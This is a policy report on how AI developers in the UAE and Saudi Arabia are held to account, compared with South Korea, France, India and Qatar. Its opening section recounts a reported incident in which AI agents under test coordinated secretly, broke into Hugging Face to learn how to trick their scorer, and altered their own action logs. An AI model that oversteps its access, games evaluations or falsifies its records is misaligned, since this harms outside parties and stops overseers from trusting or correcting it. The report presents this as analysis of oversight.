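In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a very hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026). Most of the table comes from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

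| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | The agents carry out the main part of the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical report, including code |
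| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research publish one of 91 pages |

The victim therefore told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew it was the cause. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to.

METR and Redwood, which also researches risks from AI, then corrected the initial explanation for the break-in. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents had at first seemed to be after the test answers, but they could already produce those. They had also tampered with the logs of their own actions. A developer needs to know this, because an agent that alters its logs is much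 harder to supervise than one that only cheats.

Even so, the outside review had large gaps. OpenAI limited it to the events of 7–13 July, and the researchers had six days. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the agents' behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs. OpenAI also omitted the prompt it had given the agents from its report. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

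Hugging Face could still have disclosed the attack if G42's agents had carried it out. A foreign victim is probably the outsider a Gulf developer would be least able to silence. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI identified itself, and the researchers could reconstruct the agents' motives only because OpenAI gave them the transcripts. If a developer had stayed quiet and shared nothing, the public might have learned of the break-in but not who was responsible.

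### The same channels in the Gulf

Reporters Without Borders ranks the UAE 158th and Saudi Arabia 176th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026, according to The New Arab's *Post-Assad Syria sees improvement in press freedoms amid worldwide decline*. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the United States has fallen to 64th, so the American press is a weaker check than it was. It was still able to report on the OpenAI incident in detail within days.

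A journalist in Abu Dhabi takes a much greater risk. Most journalists in the UAE are foreigners whom the government can deport, and editors commonly censor themselves, according to the US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*. In 2025 the government merged its media regulator with the state news agency, WAM, State Media Monitor reports. The resulting National Media Authority both publishes the official news and regulates other news outlets.

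Employees have similar reasons to keep quiet. Nearly 90% of the UAE's 10 million people are expatriates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). Most foreign workers need an employer to sponsor their residence visa, so an engineer who loses her job may also have to leave the country. Some AI specialists qualify for a "golden visa", which lasts up to ten years and doesn't depend on one employer. This eases the pressure but doesn't protect them from prosecution or deportation.

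An employee who criticises a state-linked developer could be prosecuted. In 2025 a UAE court upheld the convictions of 53 human-rights defenders and dissidents, which Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) calls unfair. Ahmed Mansoor, an engineer who campaigned for human rights, received a ten-year sentence in 2018 over social media posts. These were political cases, and nobody is known to have gone to prison for criticising an AI company's safety tests. But employees can't be sure that officials will treat such criticism differently when the company's chairman is also the national security adviser.

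The risks are even greater in Saudi Arabia. In a statement on ReliefWeb, Reporters Without Borders attributes the kingdom's 14-place fall in its press freedom index to violence against journalists, including the execution of Turki al-Jasser in 2025. In 2022 a Saudi appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for her activity on Twitter. Judges later reduced the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

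Legislators and courts can't make up for this. According to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), the country bans political parties and holds limited elections for an advisory body, while all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers. The Saudi king appoints the kingdom's consultative council. Neither body could realistically force G42 or Humain to release a test report against the leadership's wishes.

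Companies have a better route in Abu Dhabi. The emirate's financial free zone has its own commercial courts, which apply English common law and employ foreign judges. A customer could write a safety promise into its contract with G42 and sue there if G42 broke it. This would help a bank or a cloud company that had negotiated such a clause, but not a member of the public.

### When the state is owner, customer and regulator

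Suppose G42's frontier committee finds that a new model is very good at breaking into computer networks. As G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon might want to sell the model, and as national security adviser he might want his own agencies to use it. He also chairs the council that helps regulate AI in Abu Dhabi. All three jobs are legitimate, but in a country with separate institutions, different people would hold them and could disagree in public.

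G42's chairman also chairs an Emirati sovereign wealth fund, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If G42 needed money to delay a dangerous model, he could probably find it quickly. But he could also let the project go ahead without persuading an independent investor or regulator.

Saudi Arabia concentrates power in a similar way. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister and chairs the Public Investment Fund, Humain's majority owner. SDAIA, the state agency that developed the first ALLaM models, also enforces the kingdom's data protection law and issues guidance on AI. Humain's cloud customers include government bodies, so the state could be judging a product it paid for, helped build and already uses.

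Western governments also have conflicts of interest, because they buy AI for their armed forces and may be reluctant to restrict a company whose models they want. But the US government does not own OpenAI, and a senator from the opposing party can criticise both the government and the company without fear of arrest.

### ToTok and other surveillance concerns

ToTok was a free messaging app that became popular in the UAE, where the authorities blocked most internet calls. In December 2019 the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the Emirati government was using the app to track people's conversations and movements. The Associated Press found company records that listed G42 as the sole shareholder. Giacomo Ziani, one of the app's creators, denied it was a spying tool, and the UAE's telecoms regulator said the law prohibited unlawful interception.

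A foreign newspaper exposed ToTok's suspected spying, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, making it much harder to obtain, without help from an Emirati court or regulator. Cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face could similarly refuse to offer an AI model. That would hurt G42 if it wanted customers abroad, but it would make little difference to a model that served only the Emirati state.

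American officials had further doubts about G42. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether the company could be trusted, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Jerusalem Post. He looked into its chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its past ties to Chinese technology and surveillance businesses. Emirati officials later learned through Gannon what Washington wanted G42 to change.

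The most serious allegation is that G42 technology reached the Chinese company Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. American intelligence agencies learned of this in 2022, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Middle East Eye. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is hard to check, but it helps to explain why American officials dealing with G42 ask far more questions about China than about biology or rogue agents.

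### What could take the place of local critics?

Several outsiders have some hold over Gulf developers:

| Outsider | How it could learn of a problem | What it could do | Main concern so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Company reports, an officer in the UAE, G42's planned chip tracking | Refuse or delay chips | Diversion to China |
| Microsoft | G42's board meetings | Object, withdraw business, sell its shares | Security and compliance, with some attention to responsible AI |
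| Financial investors | Board seats, company accounts | Refuse new money, sell their shares | Returns |
| Foreign staff | Their own work | Resign, speak out from abroad | No public case about model safety |
| Foreign press | Officials, former staff, documents | Damage a company's reputation, prompt inquiries | China, surveillance, business ties |

#### American chips

Washington's control over chip exports gives it strong leverage over G42, which gave up its Chinese equipment to get the chips. According to the Federal Register, the Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to help monitor trade in sensitive goods. But the officer is there to check whether goods have been diverted, and would not flag a server that stays in Abu Dhabi and is used to train a dangerous model.

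The department's critics in Congress have the same priorities. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seven questions about the July export rule. They covered smuggling, Chinese access to G42's chips and the UAE's absence from the international export-control groups, but not what G42 might train. Two House Democrats, in a letter published by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026), asked six questions about how officials reached the decision, possible political influence and diversion. They didn't mention model safety either.

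The department could change this when G42's exemption comes up for renewal in April 2027. It judges applications for approved status by their effect on American national security, a criterion probably broad enough to include a model that helps people make biological weapons. It could require G42 to publish its dangerous-capability tests, or at least show them to the government's testers at CAISI. G42 has already promised such tests in its framework, so the company would struggle to call the condition unreasonable.

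#### Microsoft and other investors

Microsoft may be able to hold G42 to commitments on safety. Its 2024 investment in G42 came with a binding agreement, which the two companies developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft said the agreement covers responsible AI development as well as security. The companies have not published the full text, so outsiders can't tell whether a dangerous model would breach it.

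Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, could ask at a G42 board meeting whether a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds. But directors normally have to keep such discussions confidential, and Microsoft, a minority shareholder, has its own reasons to want G42 to keep receiving chips. Smith is therefore more likely to argue with the chairman in private than in public. Microsoft's board seat also gives it no authority over TII, MBZUAI or Humain.

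People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become an American company owned mainly by US investors, The Jerusalem Post reports. G42's own statement in November was much vaguer. A real American takeover, not just registration in the US, would improve accountability more than any other change discussed here, because US courts could demand G42's records and Congress could summon its managers.

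Humain's planned stock-market listing could also help, since listed companies have to tell investors about important risks. But these disclosures mainly cover what could hurt the share price. A model that helped criminals abroad might be dangerous for years before it cost Humain's shareholders money.

#### Foreign staff and foreign newspapers

Researchers can punish a developer by leaving, and good ones are hard to replace. But when a researcher quietly leaves for a better-paid job, outsiders learn nothing about the developer's work. If the Falcon researchers who left TII had any complaints about safety, those complaints have not become public.

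MBZUAI's staff in California are best placed to speak out. They don't depend on an Emirati visa, and California's law on frontier models protects certain employees who report serious dangers. G42's staff hotline could help if managers want to hear about a problem, but it doesn't inform the public.

American and British newspapers have uncovered a great deal about G42, often with help from officials in Washington. Those officials know about intelligence reports and chip licences, but they are less likely to know if a team in Abu Dhabi skipped a test of a model's biological risks. The foreign press will therefore probably keep finding out more about G42's links to China than about the safety of its models.

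### Do the Trump family's business ties weaken American pressure?

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The two men who signed for the buyer also held top positions at G42, according to *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026). Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, lists himself as an adviser to World Liberty. The Wall Street Journal made the stake public a year later.

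By then the Trump administration had concluded the chip agreement with the UAE and approved G42's first direct purchase. It later issued the July 2026 rule, reportedly against the recommendations of the Commerce Department's career staff. Democratic lawmakers put the Trump side's income from the World Liberty sale at $187 million in one letter and $263 million in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

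World Liberty says any claim that the deal influenced chip policy is "100% false". The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflict of interest. G42 did not immediately respond when Weiss asked for comment.

Other plausible reasons for the administration's decisions include the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its promised investments. Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the fighting began and pointed to India, which had received better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner. The July rule's deadline and its clause about G42 becoming American would also be odd terms for a simple favour. No public evidence shows that the World Liberty money changed a decision.

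The payment still makes American pressure less credible. To make G42 test a model properly, an official might have to threaten to stop its chip shipments, and G42 would have to believe the threat. Sheikh Tahnoon could reasonably doubt that Trump's appointees would want a public fight with a business partner of Trump's family. The officials might share that doubt and not raise the matter.

American institutions have responded slowly. In February 2026, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that he had not discussed the UAE's status with World Liberty or the president's family. He did not answer when a member asked whether Lutnick had. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could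 ask for documents but could not force officials to provide them.

In October a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing digital currency, also sued Trump and World Liberty, alleging that the Emirati investment and MGX's use of World Liberty's currency broke the constitutional ban on payments from foreign states. Circle says it had no part in the lawsuit, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). The case may well fail, but a small shareholder in another company could at least bring it against a sitting president, and it is hard to imagine anyone bringing a similar case against Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi.

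### Could a ruler simply order caution?

Defenders of the Gulf's system can point out that a determined ruler acts faster than a legislature. If Sheikh Tahnoon or the Saudi crown prince became worried about a model, he could stop its release the same day, without having to consider shareholders or the next election. An American chief executive who did this might lose the market to a rival and then lose his job.

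G42's break with China is the best evidence for this view. By April 2024, about a year after the CIA sent Gannon to Abu Dhabi, the company had cut enough of its ties to China to win Microsoft's investment. Few large companies could change suppliers and partners so quickly.

However, G42 made those changes under heavy American pressure and in exchange for chips and Microsoft's money. The episode shows that Abu Dhabi's leaders can act fast when an outsider offers them enough in return. Nobody has yet made them a comparable offer for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

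A ruler also has to know that something is wrong. OpenAI's managers took a week to discover that their own agents had attacked another company, even though they had monitoring systems and could question the engineers directly. Gulf researchers are sometimes willing to report bad news. MBZUAI, for example, published K2 Horizon's poor results on malicious tasks. But it might take more courage to tell the crown prince that an expensive national project had failed its safety tests.

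TII has apparently still not published a safety framework 21 months after the Seoul deadline, which offers a simple test of the argument. Abu Dhabi's crown prince chairs TII's parent council, which could have ordered the institute's managers to write the few pages needed in a week.

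## Are developers in other host countries in the same position?

Mistral in France and Motif Technologies, a start-up in South Korea, appear to have trained stronger models than any Gulf developer, though neither has reached the frontier. Both depend on American chips, as the Gulf does. But French and Korean buyers don't need a US licence for those chips, and the people who govern France and South Korea don't chair the companies. Democratic governments have to defend their AI spending in public, but except in the European Union, they supervise dangerous models much less closely.

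### How many governments want their own AI?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. By mid-2026 it listed 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023 (*Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Most build data centres or give researchers access to computing power.

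About 63 of the projects involve models. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that 25 of these name the open-weight model they build on, which is usually foreign, and that 14 of the 25 use Meta's Llama. The same page counts 21 projects that train from scratch, or a third of the total, while the other page gives about 40%. The higher figure may include projects that both train from scratch and build on an existing model. The April edition had four of those, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's authors.

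Infrastructure projects in the CNAS index commonly rely on American hardware, and Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of them. The UAE stands out for the size of its investment. It and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, though that total includes announced plans as well as money already spent.

### South Korea's tournament

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a contest to develop a national model. Fifteen consortia applied and five were accepted. The government planned to provide chips, data and money, and to eliminate teams about every six months until two remained. The target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

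Motif, which joined late, had the best result. In August 2026 its Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 37 for Upstage's model, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The leading Claude Opus model scored 63. A Korean model would have needed more than 57 to meet the government's target, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

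MBZUAI's K2 Horizon came out two weeks later, and its earliest listed score is 37.8. If that score comes from the same version of the index, K2 Horizon was nine points behind Motif 3 and about level with Upstage's model.

Motif has fewer than 30 employees and trained its model on 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Its computing cost about $15 million, including experiments, according to Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, that would buy:

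7.5 million hours × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

MBZUAI used about as much compute as Motif to train the six K2 Horizon models, not counting its experiments, so a shortage of chips can't explain why the Gulf's best model trails Motif's. Motif put its compute into one model instead of six, and may have had better methods. It may also have trained its model to do well on the tests, though Korean officials said they had found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

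The government then eliminated Motif. Kan and colleagues report that Motif had the best benchmark results but came last with the expert reviewers and the test users. They call the judging "frustratingly opaque" and note that the users knew whose model they were testing, which may have favoured famous companies.

Officials had been just as strict in January, when they removed Naver, South Korea's biggest internet company, from the contest, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver had used components from Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. Humain, by contrast, based its whole Arabic model on a Chinese one and presented it as a step towards Saudi independence in AI.

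#### A bigger attempt in 2027

South Korea now plans a separate frontier programme. The government wants to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a developer from March 2027, including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Private companies would have to match the investment.

The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per chip, nearly four times Epoch AI's estimate for a GB300 and its share of the building at Stargate UAE. It presumably covers much more than the chips. If each Rubin chip is as fast as four H100s, which is a rough guess, 10,000 of them could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation. That is less than half of what G42 could do with the 35,000 GB300s in its 2025 approval. But the Korean chips would be for a national model, whereas G42 has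 not promised any of its chips to its researchers.

Like the Gulf states, South Korea plans far more capacity than its own developers are likely to use. Three Korean groups intend to build 8.4 GW of data centres by 2029, and Kan and colleagues expect them to sell much of that capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI.

### France: a stronger model, with open weights

Mistral has a good claim to be the leading developer in any host country. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked its Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis's index, so Motif 3's score has presumably fallen to 38 or below since the tests got harder. K2 Horizon scored 31, probably on a similar version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3.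 At least five Chinese open models also beat Large 4, the best of them by eight points.

Mistral reports that it trained its previous flagship from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips and used newer Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4. In 2025 it announced a cluster of 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips near Paris. Mistral is a private company. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11% of it in 2025, and the French state's investment bank, Bpifrance, has a smaller stake.

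In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX joined Mistral, Nvidia and Bpifrance in a plan for a 1.4 GW campus near Paris, due to start operating in 2028. The partners have not promised Mistral the whole campus, so it may have to share with larger customers, as Gulf developers may.

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but, like TII, missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. Missing it matters more for Mistral because its Large 4 model is good at cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 82% on one end-to-end test, which Mistral calls the highest result of any model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost nothing, but they had declined some of the tasks. Mistral has since released Large 4's weights. G42 would find it hard to publish such a model under its own framework.

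The release may have added little to the danger, though. Large 4 did much worse on two other cybersecurity tests, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download, has a higher score across all three.

The EU's rules on severe risks apply to Large 4 if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model uses about 50 billion parameters per token, so the main training phase alone would pass that level at:

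10^25 ÷ (6 × 50 × 10^9) ≈ 33 trillion tokens

K2 Horizon's 32B model was trained on 24 trillion tokens, so Large 4 could be above or below the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to Large 4's training compute. If the rules apply, Mistral must give the EU's AI Office an assessment of the model's severe risks or face a fine. No public authority in the Gulf is known to require such an assessment from a developer.

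### India and Qatar

India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. By late 2025 its government had arranged access to about 38,000 chips, which start-ups and universities can rent at subsidised prices. The strongest local model is probably a 105-billion-parameter one that Sarvam, a private start-up, introduced at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026. It is far less prominent in international rankings than Motif 3 or Large 4.

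G42 is to supply India with a supercomputer. According to G42, it will consist of 64 Cerebras machines, which G42 and a government computing centre will install and run. Universities, companies and ministries will be able to use it under "India-defined governance frameworks" (quoted in The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 and MBZUAI join US firm Cerebras*, 2026), and all data will stay in India. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to build supercomputer for India* (2026) notes that there was no timetable when G42 announced the project, and G42's statement in May on the commercial terms didn't include one.

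The promised speed is 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10^18 operations a second. If Cerebras counts operations as Nvidia does, that equals about 8,000 H100s, enough for roughly 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a 90-day run. India could use the system to train a model with more than four times the compute of K2-V2, the Gulf's largest run so far, but only about 4% of Grok 4's. Indian researchers would depend on an Emirati operator as well as an American chipmaker. But India is in a better position with the UAE than the UAE was with Washington, because India has other suppliers and a large pool of its own computing power.

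Qatar resembles its Gulf neighbours more closely. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, owns the AI company Qai, which formed a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025. Qai is installing AI chips in Qatar with a local data-centre company, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). The country's best-known model is Fanar, an Arabic model from a research institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University. Its first two versions were a small model trained from scratch and a model built on Google's Gemma.

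Qatar needs US licences for advanced chips, as Saudi Arabia does, but Qai is also investing in places where licences are not an obstacle. Qai and Brookfield plan a data centre at a British power station, with a first phase of up to 100 MW in early 2028, according to EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026). The site's main attraction is its existing grid connection. Qatari researchers could in principle train a model there, although the project needs large cloud and AI customers to pay for itself.

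### The five countries compared

| Country | Chips for local developers | Strongest local model | Owner | Seoul commitments | Domestic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 768 B200s for Motif, 10,000 Rubin chips planned | Motif 3 | Private start-up | Naver and Samsung signed, Motif did not | Parliament, press, AI law |
| France | 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips announced | Mistral Large 4 | Private company | Mistral signed | Parliament, press, EU regulators |
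| India | About 38,000 in a national pool | Probably Sarvam's 105B model | Private start-up | No Indian signatory | Parliament, courts, voluntary AI guidelines |
| Qatar | – | Fanar | University of the state-backed Qatar Foundation | No Qatari signatory | Appointed advisory council |
| UAE | Part of G42's share, size unclear | K2 Horizon | State university | G42 and TII signed, MBZUAI did not | Very few |

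In both South Korea and the UAE, the companies that built the best models did not sign at Seoul. Naver signed and has published a safety framework, but it is out of South Korea's national contest, and none of the three remaining teams (LG, SK Telecom and Upstage) signed. A government could fix this by requiring a safety framework from any company that receives public chips.

### Do democratic hosts supervise their developers more closely?

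South Korea, for example, scrutinizes its spending on AI development more closely than the Gulf states do. In October 2026 its science minister had to defend the national model project at the National Assembly's annual audit. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that one professor doubted the project would still be needed once a frontier model existed, and another urged the government to set clear goals and avoid paying twice for the same data. At a briefing that month, a question that G42's chairman seems unlikely to face was put to the vice minister, who was asked whether the government had designed the project badly, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Parliament also has to approve the 2027 budget before the ministry can choose a developer, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans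 to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*.

This scrutiny has mostly concerned spending and fairness, not how the models could be misused. The state's benchmark for the contest covers safety and reliability, but the ministry didn't publish how the teams ranked in each part of the evaluation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. SK Telecom's A.X K1 had about 33 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, so training it took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines in the first year. India has no comparable law and relies on voluntary guidelines.

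The EU is the clearest exception, because it sets a lower threshold and can impose much larger fines. But it has been able to impose these fines for only a few months, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will treat Mistral.

The biggest difference from the Gulf may be the risk to employees who disclose safety problems. An engineer at Mistral or SK Telecom who told a reporter about a skipped safety test might lose her job, but she would be unlikely to face deportation or prison. Employees have weaker protection in India, which Reporters Without Borders ranked 151st of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, not far above the UAE.

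South Korea's frontier programme would also bring it closer to the Gulf, because the state would be regulating a developer in which it had invested billions. The government plans to take shares in the company so that the public benefits from any profits. The science ministry runs the programme and also enforces the AI Basic Act, though its minister would still have to answer to parliament for both the investment and the regulation.
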